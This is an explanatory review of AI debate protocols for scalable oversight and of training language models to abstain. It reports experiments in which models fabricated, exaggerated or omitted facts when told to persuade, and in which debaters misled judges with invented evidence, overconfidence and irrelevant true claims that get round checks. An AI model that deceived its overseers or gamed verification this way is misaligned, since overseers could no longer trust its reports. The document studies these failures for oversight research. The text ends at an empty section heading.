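Alice needs only one stable argument for a true claim, and the payoffs give her a reason to look for one. If every argument she can find is fragile, she may lose even though she and Bob both know she is right. She is then like the supplier with a safe but untested batch. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for less exact ones.

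### What the prover-estimator theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem guarantees an honest prover, Alice, an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) from the debate, however powerful or dishonest Bob is, provided that she can correctly answer every part and her argument is ρ-stable.

The soundness theorem limits what a dishonest prover can earn. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that holds her average payoff to at most

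(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an allowance that Bob can shrink by doing more work. This holds even if her arguments are unstable and nobody can solve their parts. With ρ = 2 and one split, an Alice who is always right can earn at least 0.25 per question, while one who is right 80% of the time can earn at most 0.20 plus η. A developer can therefore tell from her average payoff whether training has worked.

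Together, the theorems imply that Alice answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in equilibrium, but the conditions are demanding. The share of questions on which she can't answer the parts must be at most ε/ρ^(d+1), and so must the share on which her argument is unstable. With ρ = 4, three splits and ε = 1%, the theorems guarantee that she is right on more than 95% of questions if each kind of failure affects at most one question in 25,600.

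Bob may also have to do a lot of work. The proof's bound on his work grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split, and with 1/η². For ten parts, the exponential term alone is about a billion. Simple cases, such as the one about factors, take far less work, but the general guarantee is practical only if Alice splits each claim into very few parts.

The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other then chooses a best response to it. Alice is the leader because Bob's winning strategy depends on hers. Suppose Alice secretly knows the number's factor but still claims the number is prime. She can pick the range that contains the factor, say that Bob's 99% is too high, and earn 0.99. Spreading his doubt evenly works for Bob only if Alice doesn't know where the factor is. He has to match whatever she can work out,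 and under the theorem he can consult her strategy to do so.

The proof constructs this reply by starting with crude probabilities and looking for a test Alice could use to tell them apart from the truth. It adjusts the probabilities to defeat that test and repeats this until no such test is left. Nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, because every adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but not that training will find him. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he has time to respond to her current strategy.

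### Choosing which part to check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* accepts the same stable arguments but doesn't use Bob's probability estimates. Alice answers a question, splits it into parts and answers each part. Her answers to the parts must imply her answer to the question. Bob calculates the argument's fragility, and Alice loses if it exceeds an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise, he picks one part at random and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way. After d splits, the judge checks Alice's answer to the small question that remains. She wins if it is right and loses otherwise.

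Bob uses a measure called fractional block sensitivity. A set of parts is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each part i a weight t_i ≥ 0 so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the parts, t_1 + … + t_q. It equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable.

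Suppose a batch counts as safe if its certificate is genuine and at least one of two inspectors found it clean. Alice argues that the batch is safe because the certificate is genuine and both inspectors found the batch clean. Her conclusion would be false if the certificate were forged, or if neither inspector had found the batch clean. The certificate therefore needs a weight of 1, and the inspectors need a combined weight of 1, which Bob can split equally between them, for a total of 2.

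Bob picks each part with a probability proportional to its weight, so he checks the certificate half the time and each inspector a quarter of the time. If Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 50% chance of picking a part she lied about. If he picked all three parts equally often, he would have only a one in three chance of finding a forged certificate.

The same reasoning works for any argument. If Alice's conclusion is false, the parts she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks one of those parts with probability at least 1/ρ. He needs to know how the conclusion depends on the parts, but not which answers are wrong.

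The table shows what this means for one split followed by a perfect check, when a successful lie gains g = 10.

| Alice's argument | Sensitivity | Chance of picking a false part if the conclusion is false | Smallest penalty L that deters the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three samples are clean, and she says all three are | 1.5 | At least 67% | 5 |
| The certificate is genuine and at least one inspector found the batch clean | 2 | At least 50% | 10 |
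| Most of 99 papers support a claim, and she says 66 do | 3.9 | At least 26% | 29 |
| Most of 99 papers support a claim, and she says 50 do | 50 | At least 2% | 490 |
| All 100 ranges contain no factor | 100 | At least 1% | 990 |

With 66 supporting papers, at least 17 must be false before Alice loses her majority, so Bob soon finds a false one. With 50, one false paper is enough for her to lose it. A limit of ρ = 4 would allow the argument with 66 papers but not the one with 50, even if all 50 papers supported the claim.

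### Why honesty becomes a dominant strategy

If Alice's answer is true and she has an argument within the limit, she wins by answering every part correctly, whatever Bob does. If her answer is false, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d in a single debate, whatever she does. Repeating the debate enough times makes it almost certain that he catches her at least once. Bob follows the same rule against any opponent, unlike in prover-estimator debate, where he needs a reply tailored to Alice's strategy. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average across questions.

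If Bob happened to know which part was false, he could win sooner by choosing it. The rule is dominant only in the sense that, with enough repetition, it wins against a false answer almost every time, so Bob can gain almost nothing by departing from it.

Suppose ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels, with 99 parts in each split. Checking everything would require about 970,000 judgements. On average, Bob catches a false answer in at least one of every 64 debates, so 293 debates are enough to catch it with 99% probability. A judge who could fine Alice could instead hold one debate and set the penalty at 63 times her gain. In general, the number of debates needed for near-certainty grows with ρ^d times the logarithm of the length of the question.

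These figures assume that the judge never errs. If the judge gets 1% of the final small claims wrong, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 293 debates about 95% of the time, so one loss is no longer enough to reject her answer. The judge can still use her loss rate, which is 1% if she is honest and at least 2.5% if her answer is false. Alternatively, a single debate with a penalty between 39 and 99 times the gain would deter her from lying without deterring her from answering honestly.

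No protocol can do much better without knowing more about how people judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers any checker that learns about the smallest claims only by asking for judgements on them one at a time. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the smallest claims are all different, a checker that is wrong with a probability of at most ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

judgements. With ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 1%, that is 63, even if the checker can see the whole argument and Bob is honest. If it asked for fewer, there would be some set of claims that it rarely looked at but that would reverse the conclusion if they were false.

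This count includes the judgements that Bob predicts for himself, so the limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate. In that protocol, the judge makes very few judgements, but Bob has to go through the whole argument. A better protocol would have to use some regularity in how people judge, instead of treating each judgement as an isolated answer.

### What the three protocols assume

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity-based debate |
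|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice must be able to do | Write out a full argument that people could check | Find a stable argument and answer its parts | Find a stable argument and answer its parts |
| What Bob must be able to do | Go through the full argument and find the wrong step | Give probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth | Calculate the argument's sensitivity and pick parts at random |
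| True claims with only fragile arguments | Can win if judgements are exact | May lose | May lose |
| When honesty wins | On each question, against any rival | On average over questions, if Bob has adapted to Alice | On each question, against any rival, after enough repeats |
| Main cost | The debaters' work grows with the full length of the argument | Bob's work grows very quickly with the number of parts in each split | The number of debates grows with ρ^d |

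The sensitivity-based protocol looks best for long arguments that combine many separate pieces of evidence. Doubly-efficient debate suits shorter arguments where every step matters, if people can judge each step precisely. Prover-estimator debate has weaker guarantees than the sensitivity-based protocol for the same class of arguments, so the case for using it now depends on whether its estimates help in training.

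In all three, people's judgements of the smallest steps determine which claims count as true. If most people share a mistake about some step, Alice can win with an argument that relies on it, just as a supplier can profit from an incorrect certificate. The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict how people will judge those steps.

### Debaters who don't know the judge

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that debaters know how the judge will decide. They know only a set of rules that the judge might be using. In each round, the debaters receive a new question, the proposer suggests an answer, and the responder can argue against it. Both then learn the judge's verdict but never the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count how often the proposer's answer is wrong.

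A debater who tries only to minimise her worst-case number of losses may learn nothing. In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the proposer can use one of two arguments. One is decisive, so the judge gives the right answer whatever the responder says. If the proposer uses the other, the judge gives whatever answer the responder names. Neither debater knows which argument is decisive.

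Suppose the responder always agrees with the proposer. There is a one-in-four chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, in which case it wins every round and never learns that it is wrong. But if the responder always disagrees, the proposer keeps losing until it tries the right answer with the decisive argument, and it makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

If the responder aims to minimise its worst-case losses, always agreeing is an optimal strategy, because in the worst case the proposer has an unanswerable argument every time and the responder loses whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues suggest minimising regret instead, which for the responder means counting only the losses it could have avoided. They prove that the number of wrong answers never exceeds the two debaters' combined regret. A protocol that rewards the responder for winning should therefore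 also ensure that the responder keeps objecting when an objection might succeed.

Lechner and colleagues also find cases where debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake, while opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time. In their example, most questions have a known answer, but the proposer has to guess which of two arguments will defend it, so it can expect to lose half of those debates. On one other question, the verdict always reveals the right answer. The proposer could ignore those verdicts and keep guessing, and its worst case would be no worse than on the harder questions, so its strategy still counts as optimal.

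This is weaker evidence against adversarial debate than it might seem, because an opposed proposer could also remember the verdict on the easy question and would then make at most one mistake. The cooperative version assumes that both debaters want the right answer, but people proposed debate because they couldn't count on that.

The results on mistaken verdicts are more worrying. Suppose the best possible learner makes at most d mistakes when the judge never errs. (Here, d measures how hard the judge's rule is to learn, not the number of splits.) Lechner and colleagues call d the debate learning dimension and show how to calculate it from the set of rules the judge might be using. If k of the verdicts are wrong, in some cases every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to kd. A learner with a cooperative pair of debaters can always keep the expected number to at most 16kd.

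In ordinary online learning, the learner is shown the true answer after every round except for k rounds, when the answer shown is wrong. Over a long run, its number of mistakes can stay close to k, so if 1% of the answers are wrong, it can eventually be wrong only about 1% of the time. In a debate, the debaters see only the judge's verdicts and have to infer the truth from them, so the error rate can remain several times higher than the judge's, however long training lasts.

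## When does persuasion without evidence still pay?

A debater who learns only from verdicts will learn to say whatever wins them, including statements that no check tests. Our supplier can likewise learn to make remarks like "our own children eat this food". Raising the penalty L for unsupported claims makes such remarks more attractive, because the supplier's other way of persuading the judge, making claims that can be penalised, now has a lower expected payoff.

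### A penalty that only changes the wording

Suppose a supplier with an unsafe, uncertified batch gains g = 10 if the judge accepts it. The judge checks half of all safety claims, never misreads the result, and accepts the claims it doesn't check. A false claim of safety is then worth 5 − 0.5L. The remark about the children leads the judge to accept the batch with probability v = 0.2 and never triggers a check, so the remark is worth 2 regardless of L.

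| Penalty L | Payoff from a false claim of safety | Payoff from the remark | Supplier's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | False claim |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | False claim |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | Remark |
| 100 | −45 | 2 | Remark |

If the supplier could only claim safety or stay silent, a penalty of 10 would make silence as good as lying. With the remark available, it gives up the false claim once L passes 6, but it goes on earning 2 however high L rises. If the judge checks a share p of claims, the switch comes at

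L = g(1 − p − v)/p.

When v is at least 1 − p, the supplier prefers the remark even without a penalty. More frequent checks therefore have the same side effect as a larger penalty.

A judge who counts only unsupported claims will think the penalty has worked. In the earlier example of 100 batches, where the judge checks every claim, the 35 suppliers without certificates would now make the remark instead of staying silent. Of their batches, 20 are safe and 15 unsafe. If the judge accepts one in five of these batches, that adds four safe and three unsafe ones on average, and the share of accepted batches that are safe falls from 92% to 89%. Suppliers make the remark whether or not their batches are safe, so the judge would do just as well to pick seven of the 35 at random.

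When checks make mistakes, a large penalty can lead even well-documented suppliers to make vague remarks instead of claiming safety. Suppose the judge applies the earlier check, which passes 95% of supported claims, to every claim. A certified supplier then prefers silence to claiming safety only if L is above 190, but it prefers the vague remark once L is above 150, because claiming safety is then worth less than 2, the value of the remark.

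### True statements that prove nothing

A supplier can also say something true, supported and irrelevant. Suppose it shows a certificate that its warehouse passed a fire inspection, and nine in ten suppliers could show one whether their batches are safe or not. The judge should multiply the odds that the batch is safe by

P(certificate | safe) / P(certificate | unsafe) = 0.9/0.9 = 1,

so an 80% chance of safety stays at 80%. If the document impresses the judge enough to double the odds, the judge ends up at 89%.

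The penalty for unsupported claims doesn't apply here, because the claim has support. Checking it can even help the supplier. The judge might ignore a passing mention of the fire inspection, but may trust the supplier more on other matters after confirming it.

### What would remove the gain

The remark brings no benefit if the judge gives it no weight, so that v is 0. The judge must then decide using only relevant claims that pass the check. A judge may announce this rule and still fail to follow it, since people can't always tell what has influenced them. The rule also disadvantages suppliers with safe but undocumented batches, who had no other way to make their case.

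Alternatively, the protocol can penalise the remark. A penalty of at least vg, which is 2 in the example, makes silence at least as good as making the remark. If the protocol recognises only a quarter of such remarks, the penalty has to be at least 8. A check can't tell true remarks from false ones here, so the penalty has to be the same for both. It must also apply to irrelevant statements, or suppliers will switch from talking about their children to talking about their fire inspections. But if it applies to too much, suppliers will stop giving the explanations that the judge needs to understand their evidence.

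### A game with checkable and uncheckable claims

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a game for studying how language models communicate when a judge can check only some of what they say. The sender (our reporter) sees 12 or 24 private attributes, each valued from 0 to 4, and the receiver (our judge) has tools for checking half of them. The three settings are job applications, medical insurance claims and used-car listings. In job applications, for example, the receiver can check an applicant's coding score but not her teamwork.

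The sender chooses which attributes to state, loses points for each one, and adds a short prose statement. The receiver can make two to four checks when there are 12 attributes, and three to eight when there are 24. It loses points for each check, and some of the checking tools are unreliable. It then estimates every attribute, including those the sender left out, and scores higher when its estimates are more accurate. The sender scores higher when the receiver's estimates are high for some attributes and accurate for the others.

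If a perfect check contradicts any value the sender stated, the sender's reward for persuasion in that round falls to zero, and the deduction for its claims still applies. Like any fixed penalty, this deters lies that gain a little better than lies that gain a lot. Ignoring the deduction for claims, a sender that would score 0.5 by being honest and 0.6 with one undetected lie should lie only if the chance of exposure is below one in six. If the undetected lie would score 0.8, the threshold rises to three in eight. An unreliable tool never triggers the penalty, so a sender can lie about some checkable attributes without risking it.

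Five language models played both sender and receiver, with 90 rounds for each pairing at each size. Senders had instructions to maximise their payoff by persuading the receiver, and to give plausible reasons for anything they left out. The results therefore show how the models persuade when told to, which may differ from what they would do unprompted.

Mahmud and colleagues scored three kinds of behaviour. Omission is the importance-weighted share of attributes that the sender didn't state. Fabrication is the weighted gap between stated and true values on checkable attributes, and exaggeration is the same gap on uncheckable ones. Fabrication and exaggeration scores measure the size of the distortion, so a fabrication score of 0.20 doesn't mean that the sender lied 20% of the time. Where a table cell has two figures, the first is for 12 attributes and the second for 24.

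| Sender | Fabrication (12 attributes) | Exaggeration | Omission | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.17 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.09 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.21 | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.52 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.47 / 0.45 |

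With 12 attributes, three of the four models that lied distorted uncheckable attributes more than checkable ones, and GPT-5 mini distorted them five times as much. We would expect this if the penalty pushes senders towards claims the receiver can't test. But the comparison is rough, because the scores also depend on the weight of each kind of attribute and how many of each kind the sender states.

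With 24 attributes, every model left out more, and the four models that exaggerated did so slightly more. Kimi's fabrication score stayed at 0.20 and Gemini's fell to 0.07. Kimi had the highest sender payoff in the smaller game, but in the larger one receivers caught its fabrications more often and Grok overtook it.

Lying about checkable facts doesn't seem to have raised payoffs much. Grok fabricated five times as much as GPT-5 mini in the smaller game, but both had an average payoff of 0.51. GPT-4.1 mini, which told no lies, came within 0.06 of the best sender's payoff in the smaller game and 0.09 in the larger one. Five models are too few to separate the effect of lying from other differences, such as how convincingly each model writes. A language model rated the senders' justifications on a scale from 0 to 5. Gemini, which had the lowest payoff in the smaller game, scored about 1, while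 the other four scored between 3.7 and 4.

To see how verifiability changes behaviour, Mahmud and colleagues had a Grok sender and a GPT-5 mini receiver play two further versions. When the receiver had no tools and claims carried no penalty, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. When the receiver saw the true value of every attribute the sender chose to state, fabrication almost disappeared, but the sender left out more and revealed mainly favourable attributes. The receiver's estimates were most accurate in this version and least accurate in the one without tools.

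The result fits the theory, since the sender switched to whichever form of persuasion the rules still allowed. But it comes from one pair of models, and the version without tools also removed the cost of making claims, which alone may have led the sender to make more false ones. Mahmud and colleagues didn't vary the size of the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how high L must be before it drives senders towards uncheckable claims.

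### What the checks were worth to the receiver

Uncheckable lies also hurt honest senders, because a wary receiver rejects some true claims. With 12 attributes, GPT-5 mini rejected true claims that carried 22% of the total weight, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1 mini, the most trusting receiver.

Spending more on checks did little to improve accuracy. In the smaller game, GPT-4.1 mini spent 1.03 per round on checks and GPT-5 mini spent 0.28, yet both scored 0.83 for accuracy. With this spending deducted, GPT-4.1 mini averaged −0.20 as a receiver and GPT-5 mini averaged 0.56.

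Receivers gained more from choosing better checks than from buying more of them. Mahmud and colleagues gave the Grok receiver a summary of which claims the most successful receivers had checked and a cap on its spending. With 24 attributes, its payoff rose by 6.5% with no loss of accuracy, mostly because it spent less on checks. With 12 attributes, the payoff rose by less than 1%.

### How a few checks can make a judge worse

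If a judge interprets every check correctly, free checks can't make its decisions worse on average, because it could always ignore them. A small experiment in 2026 found that real checks can make decisions worse on average. It used debates about three invented worlds, so that no model could know the answers from its training. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, read a page-long description of a world and debated a question about it, one assigned to defend the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one.

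The judge read three rounds of debate but didn't see the description. It could then ask a limited number of questions to another copy of the model, which did have the description. The judge could ask whether the description supported a particular assertion, and the copy could answer only "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judge was either Llama 3.3 70B or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

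| Questions allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge | Debates per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% | 318 |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% | 318 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% | 318 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% | 318 |
| 20 | 0% | Not tested | 39 |

When the larger judge could ask two questions, it chose the wrong side in 30 debates, compared with six when it could ask none. The judges saw the same debates each time, so the difference can't be due to harder debates. The smaller judge's errors rose by a similar number of percentage points but from a much higher base, so its increase is less certain.

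The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without questions but wrong with them, and found two main causes. One was that the judge asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater and received the answer "no", which happened in about 60% of these cases for the larger judge. For example, one question was whether a government had paid a fine of iron "without dispute". The description recorded the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the correct answer was "not addressed". The model answered "no", and the honest debater lost credibility over a detail that didn't matter.

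The other cause was the fire-inspection problem. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received the answer "yes", and concluded that this debater had the better case. This accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes. A more reliable source of answers would fix the first cause but not this one. A debater rewarded for winning could exploit it by filling its statements with true but irrelevant claims for the judge to confirm.

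The dishonest debater in this experiment had no such incentive, because the protocol had no payoffs or penalties and told it which side to take. The models were also small by current standards. The 318 debates came from only 106 questions, three debates each, so they are not fully independent. The result for 20 questions is weak evidence that enough checks solve the problem, because with no errors in 39 debates, the true error rate could still be as high as 9%.

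It is also unclear why the larger judge did so well without any checks. Every judge read a debate, so the experiment can't show how often the larger judge would have picked the right answer from the question and the two answers alone.

### Quotations that the judge can trust

A protocol can avoid choosing what to check by checking every piece of evidence automatically. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where debaters argued about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. A program compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified and anything else as unverified. The researchers instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations.

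With these debates, language-model judges chose the right one of two answers 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without help, the models were right 48% of the time and the humans 60%. When a single adviser argued for an answer that was equally likely to be right or wrong, the models were right 54% of the time and the humans 78%.

Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. This made the judge's verdicts more accurate when models debated each other, because the debater with the right answer benefited more. It made verdicts less accurate when a single model advised the judge, because the extra skill helped most when the adviser was defending a wrong answer.

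Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates in which the judge can verify evidence. Without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not tell. But verification shows only that the quoted words appear in the story, so a quotation can pass the check even if it is irrelevant to the question or comes from a character who is lying.

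The rival therefore has to supply the missing context. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had argued weakly, most often by choosing poor quotations. With a lone adviser, their mistakes usually came from failing to draw out important passages that the adviser hadn't mentioned.

### Invented evidence and overconfident claims

Debaters may also misrepresent evidence that the judge can see. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, studied debates about whether a language model's response to a task contained an error. One debater had to argue that it did and the other that it didn't. The judge could see the task and the response.

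Debaters who were trying to win misled the judge in three ways. Some offered false evidence, typically by misstating what the task required. One dismissed the cost of a scooter as an unnecessary part of a maths problem. Some made claims with far more confidence than they had grounds for, and others moved the argument to side issues. Checking quotations could catch some of the false evidence, but the other two tactics are persuasion-only strategies in our sense.

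Chen and colleagues compared these competitive debates with a collaborative version that asked debaters to fill gaps in each other's reasoning and adopt each other's valid points. The table gives the results for responses written by GPT-4, from a 2026 revision of the paper. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, giving more weight to the first.

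| First debater, also used as judge | Second debater | First model alone | Competitive debate | Collaborative debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini | 81.7 | 80.2 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 84.7 |

In all four pairings, the judge was more accurate answering alone than after a competitive debate. The loss was greatest when GPT-4o mini judged a debate against DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. Competitive debate also became less accurate as the number of rounds increased. For debates in which the two models initially disagreed, another model rated their claims against the task. Competitive debates had the highest share of claims rated as contradicted by the task.

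Part of the gap comes from the design. The collaborative version held a debate only when the two models disagreed, while the competitive version held one for every case. Even if both models correctly judged that a response had no error, one of them still had to argue that it did. Chen and colleagues found that skipping these debates improved the competitive scores, but the scores stayed below the collaborative ones for every pair of models.

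The collaborative debaters also had to quote the task, state their confidence and admit a possible flaw in their own argument. Removing all three requirements lowered the score for Llama and GPT-4o mini only from 86.2 to 85.6, so most of the benefit seems to have come from telling the models to cooperate. That instruction gives debaters no incentive to cooperate, and a debater who gains by winning would have a reason to ignore it.

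Chen and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the judge of a competitive debate can do no better than ignore everything the debaters say, because it carries no information about the truth. The proof assumes that debaters of unlimited skill can argue equally well whatever the facts are. That assumption fails if only the honest side can show certain evidence. The matching result for collaborative debate assumes that both debaters want the judge to learn the truth, which is what a payoff rule is supposed to bring about.

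### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge's prior beliefs also affect how much it changes its mind. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. Each participant judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after a conversation with GPT-4o. In half of the 896 sessions, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers, and in the rest, a single adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer. The debaters and the adviser all had relevant sources to cite.

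Rahman and colleagues report accuracy figures for each kind of session, so we can calculate how often the judge held the wrong answer before and after.

| Arrangement | Sessions | Judge wrong before | Judge wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone adviser defending the false answer | 230 | 39% | 63% |
| Lone adviser defending the true answer | 218 | 38% | 16% |
| Debate | 448 | 37% | 30% |

An adviser without a rival was very good at defending falsehoods and even better at defending the truth. But the judge couldn't know which it was doing, and average accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. With a rival present, the false answer won less than half as often as without one. In the supplier's calculation, a rival lowers v, the chance that a claim is accepted on talk alone, even without a penalty.

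Debate helped judges with mainstream views more than sceptical judges. Mainstream judges were right 71% of the time after a debate and 56% after hearing a lone adviser. For sceptical judges the figures were 69% and 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). When a lone adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges gave it up 60% of the time and sceptical judges 39% of the time. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after also became more confident, by 20 points on a 100-point scale with a lone adviser and 10 points with a debate.

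Little of this persuasion was emotional. Two language models classified the arguments, and appeals to empathy and personal stories were rare. The most common tactic was to present conflicting evidence, which appeared in about two-thirds of debates and about half of the sessions with one adviser. An adviser could defend a false claim by citing real research selectively, so checking that each source existed would often have revealed no problem.

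Knowing the judge's beliefs didn't help debaters mislead the judge in an experiment by Rahman and colleagues. They used GPT-4o as the judge and gave it the background and beliefs of the human participants. It was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew those beliefs and 77.3% when they didn't. A single adviser who knows the judge's beliefs may be more dangerous, because no opponent is there to answer arguments tailored to those beliefs.

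## Do trained language models respond to these penalties as the theory predicts?

A model trained with a payoff rule may not become honest, even if the rule makes honesty a best response. In the theory, a best response is one with the highest expected payoff. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model learns only from the responses it produces, and the algorithm may not preserve the ratios between payoffs that the designer chose.

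In the simplest test, one model can either attempt a question or answer "I don't know". The model has no opponent and no evidence to withhold.

### Telling a model what a mistake costs

Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) and "I don't know" scores 0. With g = 1 and L = t/(1 − t), the confidence threshold L/(g + L) from the supplier's case equals t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2).

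If the instructions state the confidence target, a single model could in principle do best at every target by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below that target. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Without a stated target, a model that answers as often as it should under one penalty will answer too often or too rarely under another.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow such a rule when it is in the prompt. The test used 12 versions of four small open models, saved at different stages of training. It used an equivalent scale on which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining t. In some trials, an extra line told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on the same 500 questions.

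| What decides whether to answer | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the rule | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| The model, given the rule and the extra line | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| A program that compares the model's confidence with t | 54% | 83% | 96% |

The extra line mattered far more than the penalty. Without the line, abstention fell as the target rose, which is inconsistent with the rule unless the target itself changes the model's beliefs. A constant high rate of abstention would have been consistent with the rule if the model were unsure of almost everything. At a target of 75%, all 12 versions scored less than they would have by never answering.

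The program in the last row used the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true, which Moon had first corrected using known answers to the same questions. At a target of 50%, it earned about 0.18 points per question on the original scale, compared with 0.05 for the model with the extra line. So the models had some useful information about their own accuracy that they didn't use. A judge could apply the threshold for them, but the correction doesn't always work on other questions. When Moon fitted it to one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the program scored worse at a target of 75% than it would have by never answering.

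Even when the prompt told the models the probability that their answer was right, they mostly ignored the threshold, averaging 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger models responded much better to a stated probability, but raising the target still barely changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

Some models respond partially to these penalties. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, for Gemma 27B, an extra percentage point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of the stated threshold. Moon also reports a later test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the target rose. At targets of 75% and 90%, all four still scored lower than they would have by never answering.

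### Training with a separate reward for abstaining

Training can apply a penalty that a prompt only describes. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% sure. For comparison, they also trained with a binary reward, which gave −1 to abstentions as well as errors. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, with retrieved documents available.

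| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Imitating the correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Under the binary reward, the model almost never abstained, as the theory predicts when abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer. With the three-way reward, it made half as many errors but also gave somewhat fewer correct answers. On questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time and answered the rest incorrectly.

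Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, a. A model that is right with probability q should answer when its expected reward for answering, 2q − 1, exceeds a, or equivalently when q > (1 + a)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
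| 0.5 | 75% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

The model abstained more as the theoretical threshold rose, but its answers were only slightly more accurate at a threshold of 75% than at 50%. It also answered too often on unfamiliar material. Under the standard three-way reward, a model that follows the 50% threshold should get more than half of its answers right. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions that Wei and colleagues did not use for training, Llama without retrieved documents got only about a third of its answers right, so it would have scored higher by abstaining.

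Training can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", which can arise early in training when a model gets few answers right. Most of the comparisons that teach it about abstaining are then between errors and abstentions, and these favour abstaining. Once the model always abstains, all its responses receive the same reward and it stops learning, even if it could have learned to answer some of the questions.

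### How an algorithm can erase the penalty

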